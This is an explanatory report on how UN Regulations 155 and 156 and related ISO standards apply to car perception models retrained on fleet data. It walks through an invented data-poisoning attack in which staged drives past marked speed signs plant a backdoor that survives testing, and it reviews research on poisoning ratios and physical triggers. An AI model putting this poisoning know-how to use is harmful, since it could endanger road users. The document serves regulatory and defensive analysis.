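# Vehicle Software Updates with Perception Models Retrained on Fleet Data: UN Regulations 155 and 156 and ISO/SAE 21434

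## The two regulations, the engineering standard and the retraining loop

Many cars now use a perception model to read speed-limit signs, follow lane markings and recognise other road users. The model is a trained neural network that turns sensor data into a description of the road scene. Carmakers keep working on these models after the sale through fleet retraining. They collect camera recordings from customers' cars, train a new version of the model on them and send it to the cars over the air (by wireless link).

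Two United Nations regulations govern such updates in Europe, Japan and several other markets. UN Regulation No. 155 (R155) covers cyber security, and No. 156 (R156) covers software updates. Where they are compulsory, a carmaker must meet them to get its vehicle designs approved for sale. Two engineering standards, ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO 24089, describe how to do much of the work that the regulations require.

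A retrained model fits poorly into this scheme. An attacker who wants to change ordinary software must get at the code, the delivery channel or the keys. But a retrained model learns its behaviour from recordings, and anybody who drives one of the cars may add to them. Manipulating a few recordings may be enough to change the model that the maker itself trains, signs and ships.

### Type approval under the 1958 Agreement

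Type approval is a public authority's certificate that a vehicle design, or type, meets a regulation. The maker needs it before sale. The authority approves the type once, and the maker can then build any number of cars to it. The authority returns periodically to check that production still conforms, normally every three years under R155.

The legal basis for the two regulations is the 1958 Agreement, a treaty dated 20 March 1958. It has 62 parties, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Its main attraction is mutual recognition, which allows a vehicle approved by one party to go on sale in the others without further controls. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to it. They belong to a 1998 agreement under which countries adopt common technical rules but do not recognise each other's approvals.

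The two regulations come from WP.29, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which meets in Geneva under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). According to the European Commission (2025), UNECE notifies the parties once WP.29 adopts a proposal, and the text enters into force unless a blocking minority objects within six months. Each party can then incorporate it into its own rules, which the European Union does by publishing it in its Official Journal.

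Each party appoints its own approval authority, which may leave the examination to a Technical Service, a testing organisation that works on its behalf. An approved car carries a mark, a circle around the letter E and the number of the country that granted the approval. E4, for instance, stands for the Netherlands.

### A certificate for the maker and an approval for the car

Both regulations work in two layers. In the consolidated text of the first, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the first layer concerns the manufacturer, which must have a cyber security management system (CSMS), the processes by which it finds, treats and monitors cyber risks. These processes must cover development, production and the years after production until the last vehicle of the type leaves the road. The manufacturer submits a signed declaration and documents describing the system. If the authority finds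 the processes satisfactory, it issues a certificate of compliance, valid for at most three years. It may check again at any time, and it must withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements.

The second layer concerns the vehicle type. To get type approval, the manufacturer needs a valid CSMS certificate and an "exhaustive" risk assessment of that type that covers the threats listed in an annex to the regulation and any other relevant risk. It must also put proportionate protections in place and test them. The authority or its Technical Service then checks the documents and tests a vehicle by sampling, which R155 directs mainly, though not only, towards risks that the assessment rates as high. The manufacturer's assessment therefore influences much of the outside testing, and a threat that it overlooked or rated low is more likely to go untested.

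R156 has the same structure. The manufacturer's certificate covers its software update management system (SUMS), the processes for assessing, documenting, securing and delivering updates, and the type approval covers the update process for a particular vehicle. The 2021 text, reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, again limits the certificate to three years. It defines software as the part of an electronic control system "that consists of digital data and instruction", and a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including changes to configuration parameters. On that definition, a neural network's weights are software, and a retrained set of weights is an update even if no code has changed. R156 also provides for an identification number, the RXSWIN, for software relevant to a vehicle's approval under another UN regulation.

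Under R155, the expiry or withdrawal of a CSMS certificate counts as a modification of the approvals that depend on it, which can lead the authority to withdraw them. Under the 2021 text of R156, by contrast, existing type approvals remain valid after the SUMS certificate expires.

Different authorities can issue the certificate and the approval. In March 2026 Germany reported a case where this had made assessment and enforcement harder, and proposed requiring a single authority for both. The United Kingdom answered that this requirement would have huge consequences for manufacturers that deal with several authorities, and that ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, the general standards for quality and environmental management, carry no such obligation. The exchange is among the working documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rulemaking. By May, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the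 Netherlands and the United Kingdom had put forward a joint proposal on the requirements for approval authorities.

A maker that retrains every quarter can ship twelve models within the life of one certificate. The authority has examined the processes that produce these models, but whether it sees any one of them before release depends first on how the maker assesses the update.

### Where the regulations apply, and since when

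R156 entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), and R155 in the same month. Entry into force makes a UN regulation available for use; national or EU law then makes it compulsory, usually in stages. The European Union made R155 compulsory for new vehicle types from 6 July 2022 and for all new registrations from 7 July 2024, according to Zastrow's (2021) slides for the carmaker Stellantis. *Navigating the road to automotive cybersecurity compliance* (Oberti, Abrate and colleagues, 2024) lists Korea and Japan as partner markets where the two regulations also matter.

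R155 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles, trailers and, in its current version, motorcycles and other light vehicles, provided that they contain at least one electronic control unit. If a manufacturer could show that a car type first approved before 1 July 2024 could not have been developed under a CSMS, it had to demonstrate only that it had adequately considered cyber security. Vehicles of such types may still be on the road and receiving updates.

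R156 applies to cars, goods vehicles, trailers and agricultural vehicles, but only if they permit software updates. Its introduction in the EU has followed a separate timetable. Zastrow's slides list it as still in preparation in 2021. For trailers, the brake supplier Haldex's *What is R156?* gives July 2024 for new types and July 2026 for new registrations. A set of amendments, the 01 series, became binding on 4 June 2026 for every party that applies R156, after no party objected (United Nations, *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156*, 2026, in French). The amendments revise the provisions on the RXSWIN, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025).

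In the United States, which is outside the 1958 Agreement, the road-safety agency NHTSA publishes non-binding cybersecurity best practices, as Oberti and colleagues note. China, also outside the agreement, has mandatory national standards on vehicle cybersecurity and software updates, which Oberti and colleagues describe as aligned with R155 and R156. A carmaker that sells one model worldwide may therefore send the same retrained network to cars under three different regimes.

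### ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO 24089

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, was published in 2021 by the International Organization for Standardization and SAE International, an association of engineers. It sets out how a company should organise cybersecurity work over the life of a vehicle, from the first concept to decommissioning. Its central method is the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which rates how much harm an attack would do and how feasible it is. The standard is not law, and approval authorities still judge against R155. R155 mentions the standard in a footnote, next to two safety standards, as an example of the specialist knowledge that an authority's staff should have. In practice the standard carries more weight than the footnote suggests. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, states in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*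 that the requirements of R155 map closely onto those of the standard. Oberti and colleagues write more cautiously that a maker that designs its systems by ISO/SAE 21434 has some confidence that they follow the principles behind the regulation.

ISO 24089, *Road vehicles — Software update engineering*, is the counterpart for R156. Published in 2023 and also voluntary, it covers the organisation that produces updates, the servers and networks that distribute them, the vehicles that receive them, and the planning of each update campaign. The Vehicle Certification Agency calls it the closest applicable standard to R156. WP.29 has an interpretation document for R156, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) records a 2025 proposal that added a mapping from the regulation's requirements to clauses of ISO 24089. The interpretation document is not mandatory either. A manufacturer may depart from either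 standard if it can satisfy the authority another way, but it then has to argue its case without the usual reference points.

### Regulations for the driving function: Nos. 171 and 185

R155 and R156 govern security and updates for vehicle software regardless of its function. Separate UN regulations govern how the software behaves on the road. For a model that reads signs, the relevant one is usually UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since 22 September 2024. It covers driver control assistance systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on a sustained basis while the driver supervises. SAE International classes these systems as level 2, partial automation. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that BMW received an early approval for the iX3, whose system lets the driver take their hands off the wheel and changes lanes after checking where the driver is looking.

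The driver remains responsible throughout. The introduction to No. 171 acknowledges that an assistance system may fail to recognise some conditions and may not follow every country's traffic rules, and it relies on the driver's continued involvement to compensate. It also acknowledges that the better a system works, the more its driver trusts it and the less closely he or she supervises it. This matters for the attack considered here, because a driver whose system has read thousands of signs correctly has no reason to check the next one.

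The new UN Regulation No. 185 covers automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task, but not assistance systems. WP.29 adopted it on 24 June 2026 in two votes. More than half of the parties to the 1958 Agreement took part in the first vote, which was unanimous, The Straits Times reported. In the second, 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted to add an identical set of rules to the 1998 agreement. The regulation requires an audited safety management system for the life of the driving system, credible test methods, continuous monitoring on the road and recording of safety-relevant data. The automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

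The United Nations (2026) sent the draft regulation to the parties by formal notice on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted, and enter into force the same day, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months. With 62 parties, that would take 13 objections. The period was still running in early December 2026 and ends on 30 January 2027. This timetable fits the January 2027 start date that the secretary of the responsible working party gave the AFP news agency, but not the UN News report, which expected entry into force in roughly one month. A workshop on implementing the regulation first met on 15 October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and a second phase of drafting is being planned.

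### How fleet retraining works

A fleet of cars records far more video than anyone could transmit or use, so each car first selects what to keep. The maker installs a selection rule, which may trigger when the model's confidence is low, when the camera data conflict with the map, or when the driver does something the model would not have predicted, such as braking for an object it missed. Engineers can also request a particular kind of scene, such as speed-limit signs half hidden by branches. When the rule triggers, the car stores a short clip and later uploads it to the maker's servers, as far as the customer's consent and privacy law allow.

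On the servers, each image needs a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. People draw boxes around signs and type in what they show. This is slow and expensive for millions of images, so part of the labelling is automated. A larger network, too slow to run in a car, can label images for the smaller one. A later frame of the same clip, taken closer to the sign, can provide the label for an earlier frame in which the sign was a few blurred pixels. The driver's behaviour can also provide a label. If a car passes a sign and settles at 50 km/h, the sign probably showed 50. This rule is right often enough to be useful, but it lets the driver, whom the maker does not know and cannot vet, influence the label as well as the image.

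The next step is training, which adjusts the neural network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an image into an answer. Training usually starts from the previous version's weights and adjusts them until the answers match the labels as closely as possible. The maker then tests the new model, typically on images kept out of the training set, and compares its results with those of the model already in the cars. If the new model does well enough, the maker signs the file of weights cryptographically, so that the cars can verify its origin, and sends it out, often to a small share of the fleet first. The cars install it and resume recording, now using the new model to identify uncertain moments.

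Outsiders affect this loop at the beginning, through the roads, signs and drivers that cars encounter. Everything from the upload onwards happens on systems that the carmaker or its suppliers run, and conventional security protects these systems best.

### Data poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning is the manipulation of training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may alter images, alter labels, or arrange real scenes so that the maker's own process produces a false label for a genuine picture. Crude poisoning makes the model worse across the board, and an ordinary test has a fair chance of showing that. A backdoor is harder to notice. It is a fault planted by poisoning that shows only when a chosen feature, the trigger, is in view. (Engineers also use the word "trigger" for the upload rule in the car, which has nothing to do with this meaning.)

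A little arithmetic explains why a network can learn such a thing. Training looks for the weights w that minimise the average error over all N examples,

L(w) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f_w(x_i), y_i),

where x_i is an image, y_i its label, f_w(x_i) the model's answer and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer. If a fraction p of the examples is poisoned, the sum splits into two parts:

L(w) = (1 − p) · L_clean(w) + p · L_poisoned(w).

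A network with spare capacity can reduce the second part by learning an exception ("if the mark is there, answer differently") while leaving the first part almost unchanged. The training procedure does not penalise the exception, because it matches the labels. But when p is tiny, learning the exception reduces the total very little, and the network may not learn it. The outcome depends on the network, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples, so it can only be determined by experiment, not from the formula alone.

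In a backdoor attack, the attacker first chooses a pattern, then uses the maker's training to create a weakness that the pattern exploits. This differs from the better-known attack of putting a sticker on a sign to confuse a model that nobody has tampered with, where the attacker has to find a pattern that exploits an existing weakness.

### An invented example

The following case is invented. It comes back throughout, so that each requirement can be tried on the same facts.

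A carmaker has 500,000 cars on the road. Each uses a camera model to read speed-limit signs for a driver-assistance function approved under UN Regulation No. 171. The carmaker holds valid CSMS and SUMS certificates. Every quarter it retrains the model on 2,000,000 sign images from the fleet, an average of four per car. It derives some of the labels from how drivers drove after the camera recorded the sign.

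Of these images, 400 come from staged drives. The attackers put a small mark on some signs that show 30, drove past them in ordinary customers' cars and continued at 80 km/h. The cars recorded the signs, and the labelling rule compared the images with the driving and labelled the signs as 80. If the upload rule selects clips in which the driver and the model disagree, it was designed to collect clips like these.

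The poisoned share is p = 400 / 2,000,000 = 0.0002, or 0.02%, one image in 5,000. In the example, this is enough to make the new model classify a 30 sign as 80 whenever the mark is present. On signs without the mark, the model does as well as one trained on clean data, so it passes the maker's tests, and the maker signs it and sends it to the fleet. Anyone who knows the mark can then put it on a 30 sign outside a school, and the assistance function in each of the maker's cars that passes will take the limit to be 80, an error the driver is supposed to notice. A car at 80 km/h carries about seven times the kinetic energy of the same car at 30.

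The recordings accurately show real roads, and the signature on the update is genuine. The attackers did not hack any car or server, steal a key or alter a file.

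## Finding manipulated fleet data in the R155 threat list

Annex 5 of R155 lists the threats that a manufacturer must consider when it assesses a vehicle type. In UNECE's consolidated text, the list has 67 numbered examples, from stolen cryptographic keys to infected storage media. None of them mentions training data, labels or machine learning. The word "backdoors" in rows 1.2 and 3.3 refers to hidden ways into a server. To work out whether R155 obliges the manufacturer to deal with poisoned sign images, an engineer therefore has to use rows that describe other attacks.

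The result depends on how the attackers got their images into the training set. In the invented example, they staged scenes on real roads by speeding in unaltered cars past marked signs.

The attackers could also have compromised a car, perhaps one of their own, and forged or altered its uploads. They could then drive past the marked sign at 30 and change the recorded speed to 80, or stay in the garage and feed the car's computer images made on a desktop computer.

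They could also have tampered with the data after the upload, on the maker's servers or at a supplier. Somebody with the right access could paste the mark into 400 images and change their labels from 30 to 80 without going near a car. The finished model may be much the same in all three cases, but most of Annex 5 concerns unauthorised access, which the staged scene doesn't involve.

### What the risk assessment has to cover

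Paragraph 7.3.3 requires the maker to identify the critical elements of the vehicle type and assess its risks, including those from interactions with external systems. The assessment must cover the threats in Part A of Annex 5 and "any other relevant risk". Paragraph 7.3.4 then requires the maker to protect the vehicle against the risks identified. The annex assigns each threat a mitigation with a code such as M9. Part B lists mitigations for the vehicle, and Part C lists those for systems outside it, such as servers. The maker must use a listed mitigation where it is relevant. If it is not relevant or not sufficient, the maker must find another appropriate one.

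The sign-reading model is almost certainly a critical element. The *Interpretation manual for AIS 189* (2024), by the Indian vehicle-testing agency ICAT, covers India's equivalent of R155 and counts elements that contribute to vehicle safety as critical. The manual draws on WP.29's interpretation document for R155, which WP.29 endorsed in November 2020 and later formally adopted, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

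An authority can refuse approval more easily if a row of Part A describes the attack. Under paragraph 5.1.3, it must refuse if the maker did not consider all the risks related to the listed threats. If the maker overlooked an unlisted threat, the authority has to argue that the assessment was not "exhaustive", which is harder. According to ICAT, the maker also submits a list of the annex threats relevant to the vehicle type and briefly explains why the others do not apply. The maker does not have to explain the absence of a threat outside the annex, so staged scenes can be missing from the file without anyone having decided to leave them out.

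The examples in the annex also influence what customers demand of suppliers. Row 4.1 covers spoofed messages, including false satellite-navigation signals. In January 2023 an expert from SAE International objected to this example because cryptographic authentication of such signals was not yet widely used in production, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023). The British expert replied that R155 did not mandate any technology. The SAE expert agreed, but said that an example may become a requirement in practice and that this had already happened to one supplier. That June, WP.29 adopted revised explanations and examples for spoofing, which took effect on 5 January 2024, GlobalAutoRegs reports. WP.29 could therefore add an example about training data within about a year, but there is little sign that its members want one. GlobalAutoRegs lists dozens of documents on R155 from mid-2024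 to May 2026, and none of their titles or summaries mentions training data or machine learning.

A maker does not have to act on every threat it considers. ICAT accepts that an assessment may rate a listed threat "not relevant" or its risk negligible, and that a negligible risk may need no mitigation. ISO/SAE 21434 provides the method for the rating.

### Software corrupted before an intact update

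Row 12.3 comes closest to describing a poisoned model. It covers software manipulated before the update process, "although the update process is intact". This is very nearly what happens when the maker signs a backdoored model and sends it to the fleet.

An engineer can reasonably enter all three routes under row 12.3 as manipulation of the software. Training data determine much of what a neural network does, as source code does for an ordinary program, so an attacker who changes the data changes the program. One can object that the attackers manipulated only images or labels, and that the maker's own training run computed the weights from them correctly, but for a neural network this is a fine distinction. The objection is stronger for a staged scene, where the images are true recordings and the maker's own rule produced the false label. Even there, the attackers chose the scene in order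 to change the software, and they succeeded.

The listed mitigation, M16, is much less useful. It requires "secure software update procedures", which R155 does not define. If these consist of signing the file, protecting it in transit and verifying it in the car, they will not detect a poisoned model, because they start only after the model is finished. Ordinary code has the same problem, since a signature does not show whether somebody altered the source code before the maker compiled it. A maker could extend its update procedures to the selection and labelling of training data, but M16 does not clearly require this. Under paragraph 7.3.4, however, a maker that has identified the risk and finds M16 insufficient needs another mitigation.

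### Tampering on the maker's servers or at a supplier

Annex 5 covers attacks on servers most clearly. Rows 1.1 to 1.3 deal with back-end servers used to attack a vehicle, through staff who abuse their privileges, unauthorised access over the internet or physical access. A training cluster that receives fleet recordings and produces models for the same fleet would naturally count as such a server. ICAT applies the same concept to the back end as to the vehicle. The maker submits a schematic of the back-end system and explains the mitigations in that system. An engineer should check that the schematic includes the image store, the labelling tool and the training cluster as well as the update servers, because threats to an omitted system are easy to miss.

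Of the listed mitigations, M2 requires controls that minimise unauthorised access to back-end systems, and M8 requires system design and access control that keep unauthorised personnel away from personal or system-critical data. Neither covers a person who is authorised to change labels because correcting them is their job. M1 does in principle, because it requires controls against insider attacks, but the annex does not name any such controls. The maker could require a second person to confirm any change from 30 to 80 and keep a log that the labelling staff cannot edit. The log would also make it easier to find all 400 changes afterwards if they came from one account.

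Rows 3.1 to 3.5 concern vehicle data on servers that is "lost or compromised". The heading explains this phrase as a data breach, and the examples are about loss and disclosure. The phrase could in theory include altered labels, but these rows add little to rows 1.1 to 1.3.

Row 27.1, on compromised parts or supplies, is the candidate for threats that come through suppliers. Its example is hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack", which closely matches a pretrained network with a backdoor. A set of labelled images fits less well because it is a supply but neither hardware nor software. The mitigation, M23, requires cybersecurity best practices for software and hardware development. Whether these include checking a supplier's labels depends on what the industry regards as best practice at the time, and a manufacturer and an authority may well disagree.

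The poor fit of row 27.1 does not excuse the maker, because paragraph 7.3.2 separately requires it to identify and manage supplier-related risks. However, ICAT accepts that a maker will find it difficult to impose legally binding requirements beyond Tier 2, the companies that supply its direct (Tier 1) suppliers. Suppose a carmaker buys its camera system from a Tier 1 company, which sends images to a labelling firm, which passes some of them to a subcontractor. The subcontractor is then a Tier 3 supplier, so the carmaker would find it difficult to legally bind the people there who decide whether a blurred sign shows 30 or 80.

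Row 28.1 fits a poisoned network badly because it concerns software bugs that create exploitable vulnerabilities. A poisoned network need not contain a faulty line of code, and the training program may have worked perfectly. The row's mitigation adds "Cybersecurity testing with adequate coverage" to M23, which directs the maker to examine the finished software, whereas most of the other mitigations considered here restrict access. However, if the test images do not include the attackers' mark, a large test set may cover the backdoor no better than a small one.

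### Forged or altered uploads from a compromised car

An attacker who wants to forge uploads must first take control of a car's computer or of the identity the car uses to report to its maker. Many rows in Annex 5 cover this. For example, row 9.1 covers an unprivileged user gaining privileged access, and row 18.3 covers the misuse of diagnostic access, such as through a device plugged into the diagnostic port. The mitigations are measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access (M9) and security controls on external interfaces (M22).

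The attacker may own the car, which makes these mitigations harder to rely on because an owner has the keys and plenty of time. R155 still covers the attack. Row 20.4 includes the falsification of driving data such as mileage, which an owner has an obvious motive to falsify before selling the car.

Row 20.4 also lists driving speed, which makes it the best match for an upload with a false speed. Two neighbouring rows are related. Row 20.2 includes a user who presents another identity to the manufacturer's back end, and row 20.3 covers circumventing monitoring systems by tampering with messages or blocking them. All three rely on access control (M7), which makes an attack harder but not impossible. One successful break-in may be enough if a single car can supply 400 images. If each car were limited to four images, the fleet average in the example, the attackers would need 100 cars or 100 stolen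 identities.

If the attackers replace the camera with a device that plays prepared video, row 32.1 applies. It covers physical manipulation and expressly includes replacing authorised sensors with unauthorised hardware. Its mitigation is again M9, which is sensible here because a computer that accepts pictures only from the camera it was paired with at the factory would reject the substitute.

The annex lists row 6.1, "Accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source", among threats to the vehicle's communication channels, although its wording seems to fit all fleet data. Under its mitigation, M10, the vehicle must verify the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives, but during an upload the vehicle is the sender. The maker can apply the same idea in reverse by having its servers verify a signature that each car adds to its clips. This would stop an outsider who has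 only copied the upload format, but not an attacker who controls the car's computer before it signs. Since M10 does not require this check, the maker would record it as another appropriate mitigation under paragraph 7.3.4.

### Staged scenes and the magnet on the gearbox

Access control does not help against people who drive past a sign in their own cars. The only close match for the staged scene is a different part of row 32.1, which includes manipulation of "the information collected by a sensor". The example is a magnet used to tamper with the Hall effect sensor connected to the gearbox. The sensor measures magnetic fields, so the magnet can give it a misleading field to measure without breaking into the electronics or altering any software. A marked sign works on a camera in a similar way, except that the magnet is on the car and the sign is beside the road.

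M9's measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access don't address this, because the attackers don't need unauthorised access. Part B of the annex repeats row 32.1 next to its mitigation, but includes only the manipulation of the manufacturer's hardware and omits the sensor information. That may be an oversight, but it leaves the most relevant words in the annex without a suitable mitigation.

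Other rows also fit poorly. Row 16.3 covers interference with sensors, but its mitigation, M20, concerns systems with remote access. For row 4.1, M10 would require a cryptographic proof of origin, which a satellite signal can carry but a painted metal sign cannot. Row 15.1 covers an innocent person who is tricked into enabling an attack, which fairly describes the engineer who starts the training run. Its mitigation, M18, limits each user's privileges to the necessary minimum, which doesn't help here because this engineer needs permission to start training runs.

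One remark in Part B of Annex 5 would help find manipulated fleet data. It notes that manipulation of sensors or transmitted data "could be mitigated by correlating the data from different sources". The remark appears beside row 20.3 and apparently also covers rows 20.4 and 20.5, which have no separate entry. These rows concern falsified vehicle data, and the word "could" makes the remark a suggestion rather than a requirement. But correlating sources is the only measure in Annex 5 that addresses whether a recording is misleading rather than who had access to it.

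The sources have to be independent. The labelling rule in the example already correlates the picture of the sign with the speed of the car, but the attackers controlled both. The maker would have to compare the label with a map or with recordings from other customers. Suppose the attackers made their 400 passes at 20 signs, 20 at each, and 60 other customers passed each sign in the same quarter and settled at a speed near 30. A rule that labels each sign by the majority of all its passes would label every image correctly. The attackers would then have to find quieter roads or put up their own signs where nobody else drives.

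Correlation can also flag correct data as suspect. A new 30 sign at a building site conflicts with the map, and the old model may misread it. A clip of the sign is valuable for retraining because those other sources are wrong. If the maker discards every clip that conflicts with them, it loses much of the benefit of collecting fleet data. It would probably have to send the doubtful clips to a person, who would at least see that the sign shows 30.

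### Is a staged scene a cyber threat?

The case for leaving staged scenes out of the assessment starts with paragraph 2.2, which defines cyber security as the protection of vehicles and their functions from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A mark on a sign does not damage a component or break into one. Paragraph 2.9 seems to support this reading, since it defines risk as the potential that a threat will exploit "vulnerabilities of a vehicle". The vulnerability here is a labelling rule in the maker's data centre that relies on drivers. On this view, poor training data are a problem for the safety engineers and for UN Regulation No. 171, whoever caused them. There is also a practical worry that the assessment would never end if every misleading sight were a cyber threat, since graffiti, dirt and a low sun can all mislead a camera.

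The broad reading relies on the duty in paragraph 7.3.3 to consider any other relevant risk and the duty in paragraph 7.3.4 to find another mitigation when the listed one is insufficient. These duties show that Annex 5 is not a complete list, but they do not by themselves bring a staged scene within the regulation's subject, because a relevant risk must presumably still be a cyber security risk.

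Other parts of the text fill that gap. Paragraph 2.12 defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or an individual, and does not mention electronic intrusion. The magnet example in row 32.1 shows that false physical input to a sensor can count as a threat. The introduction to Annex 5 also tells makers to consider the possible impacts of an attack, partly because this may help them identify additional risks. One listed impact is "Software modified, performance altered". An engineer who asks how someone could cause that impact in a retrained network will consider the training data fairly soon.

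The broad reading is stronger, mainly because poisoning changes the car's software. The narrow reading is most plausible when somebody puts a sticker on a sign to confuse an untouched model, since every electronic component stays as it was. Staged training scenes change the weights in the computers of 500,000 cars and add an exception that the attackers chose. That is a threat to electronic components, even though it began with paint on a sign. Paragraph 2.2 does not require the threat to arrive through an electronic connection. The phrase "vulnerabilities of a vehicle" in 2.9 cannot be taken too literally either, since rows 1.1 to 1.3 concern weaknesses in servers and Part C exists to deal with them. The broad reading need not make the assessment endless, because the attackers' intent and the lasting change to the software distinguish poisoning from graffiti and a low sun.

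The broad reading is still open to doubt, because R155 never defines "cyber" and an authority could hold that the word implies electronic means. The magnet is the best evidence against that view, but it is only one example in one row. A maker loses little by adopting the broad reading, because it must deal with forged uploads and altered labels under either reading, and a check on the content of the training data would also catch some of those.

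### The interpretation document and Supplement 4

Guidance on R155 does not settle the dispute. ICAT's manual gives no guidance on the definitions, including the one in paragraph 2.2, but its guidance on identifying risks is closer to the broad reading. Under the manual, a maker should consider all probable sources of risk, including connected services and dependencies outside the vehicle. A maker fails the requirement if it assesses its vehicles in isolation from the other systems they depend on, or if it treats identifying risks as a one-off task. A retraining loop is a dependency of this kind, though the manual does not mention one.

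Authorities could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model. *Cyber Security Approval Criteria* (2024), a paper published by SAE International, points out that mutual recognition presupposes uniform criteria, but none exist at product level. R155 requires each authority to tell the others which methods and criteria it uses, and they may comment. If they cannot agree, GRVA, the WP.29 working party for automated and connected vehicles, must settle on a common interpretation that all of them must apply. An authority could use this procedure to seek an answer on staged scenes.

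GRVA approved a clarification of the scope of R155 in September 2026, but it does not address manipulated fleet data. It came from a workshop on implementing the regulations and was meant to exclude equipment that poses no cyber security risk, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026). As GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, the draft that GRVA discussed in May would exempt two kinds of equipment from further assessment: equipment with negligible cyber risk of its own that connects only through an approved interface, and standard domestic, business or industrial equipment that takes only power from the vehicle, such as a refrigerator in a camper van. The draft proposed no change to paragraphs 2.2, 7.3.3 or 7.3.4, or to Annex 5. The session report in *UN R155* shows that the approved text goes to WP.29 as draft Supplement 4 for a vote in March 2027. With the usual six months for objections, it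 could not enter into force before about September 2027. At the September session, GRVA also added text to the interpretation document about vehicles that another company has converted.

Two British proposals come closer to the problem. In September 2025 the United Kingdom proposed a supplement to close two gaps in R155, one in software development and the other concerning companies that operate automated vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2025). In April 2026 it argued that R155 covers risks from suppliers, whereas operators are customers, and that the regulation does not define how makers should manage risks from customers (summarized by GlobalAutoRegs). It suggested new entries in Annex 5. The proposal does not address training data, but the same argument applies there. A driver whose car records signs for the next model supplies the maker with training data but is a customer,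 so the duty to manage supplier-related risks in paragraph 7.3.2 does not obviously apply.

The table sets out the rows an engineer would enter for each route.

| Route | Annex 5 row | Listed mitigation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 12.3, software manipulated before an intact update | M16, secure update procedures | Protects the finished model, not the data behind it |
| Servers | 1.1, insider | M1, controls against insider attacks | Names no control over staff who may change labels |
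| Servers | 1.2 and 1.3, internet or physical access | M2 and M8, access controls | Little, if the maker includes its labelling and training systems |
| Supplier | 27.1, compromised parts or supplies | M23, best practices for development | Does not mention data; binding contracts are difficult beyond Tier 2 |
| Servers or supplier | 28.1, software bugs | M23 and testing with adequate coverage | A poisoned model may contain no bug, and testers do not know the trigger |
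| Compromised car | 20.2 to 20.4, false identity, monitoring or driving data | M7, access control; for 20.3 and apparently 20.4, a suggestion to correlate data | One successful break-in may suffice; correlation is optional |
| Compromised car | 32.1, replaced sensor | M9, prevent and detect unauthorised access | Owners have unlimited physical access |
| Compromised car | 6.1, untrusted source | M10, vehicle verifies messages it receives | The vehicle is the sender; the servers need a check of their own |
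| Staged scene | 32.1, manipulated sensor information | M9, prevent and detect unauthorised access | The attackers need no unauthorised access |
| Staged scene | No exact row; "any other relevant risk" in 7.3.3 | None; another appropriate mitigation under 7.3.4 | The maker must recognise the threat and devise the mitigation itself |

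## How much manipulated data it takes to corrupt a perception model

The invented example is based on the assumption that 400 poisoned images among 2,000,000 are enough to plant the backdoor. A risk assessor needs to know whether that is realistic. The evidence comes from researchers who poisoned their own training sets, and they usually report two results. The first is the success rate, which is the share of test scenes containing the trigger in which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. The second is the model's accuracy on scenes without the trigger, which must stay high for the model to pass the maker's tests.

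### From stop signs to lane markings

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a classifier for US street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it had a special sticker on it. Many companies left training to a cloud provider or started from a network that somebody else had trained, and they worried that a dishonest supplier could return a backdoored network that did well on the customer's own tests. Their attacker controls the whole training run, whereas customers who feed images into a carmaker's retraining loop control only a little of the data.

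Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, assumed an attacker in that weaker position. Their trigger was a pair of traffic cones at the edge of the neighbouring lane, one upright and one fallen over. This arrangement looks natural on a road, but they did not find it in common traffic datasets. They added the cones to between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a public dataset of highway scenes, and redrew the lane boundaries in those images to point the wrong way.

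Twenty poisoned images were enough to corrupt each of the four lane-detection models tested. When the cones were in view, the poisoned models' predictions of the car's direction were off by 16 to 25 degrees, depending on the model, compared with 1 to 3 degrees for clean models on the same scenes. Using 100 poisoned images instead of 20 made little difference. Without the cones, the poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones. The test sets were small, with 50 images each, but the researchers also tested the attack outdoors on a Baidu Apollo test car and a small unmanned ground vehicle. The ground vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one and drove into the trees at the roadside.

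### Attacks that need wrong labels

The easiest way to plant a backdoor is to train the network on examples that contain the trigger and have the wrong label. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls this a dirty-label attack and contrasts it with clean-label attacks, in which a human annotator would agree with every label.

Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, poisoned 10% of the training images for four lane-detection models, a far larger share than Han and colleagues did. They used an image generator to add a patch of mud or a traffic cone to the road, and shifted, rotated or deleted the lanes in the labels. With mud as the trigger, the attack's average success rate was between 80.7% and 95.4% on TuSimple. It was between 66.5% and 76.4% on CULane, which has 88,000 training images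 from more complicated city roads. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most about three percentage points.

They then photographed real cones on closed roads, by day and by night. One of the poisoned models shifted the lanes as intended in 57% of 100 photographs, compared with 74% on dataset images with the mud trigger. They did not use the model's output to drive a car. They also assumed that the attacker knows the training set and the model's design, which a customer normally would not.

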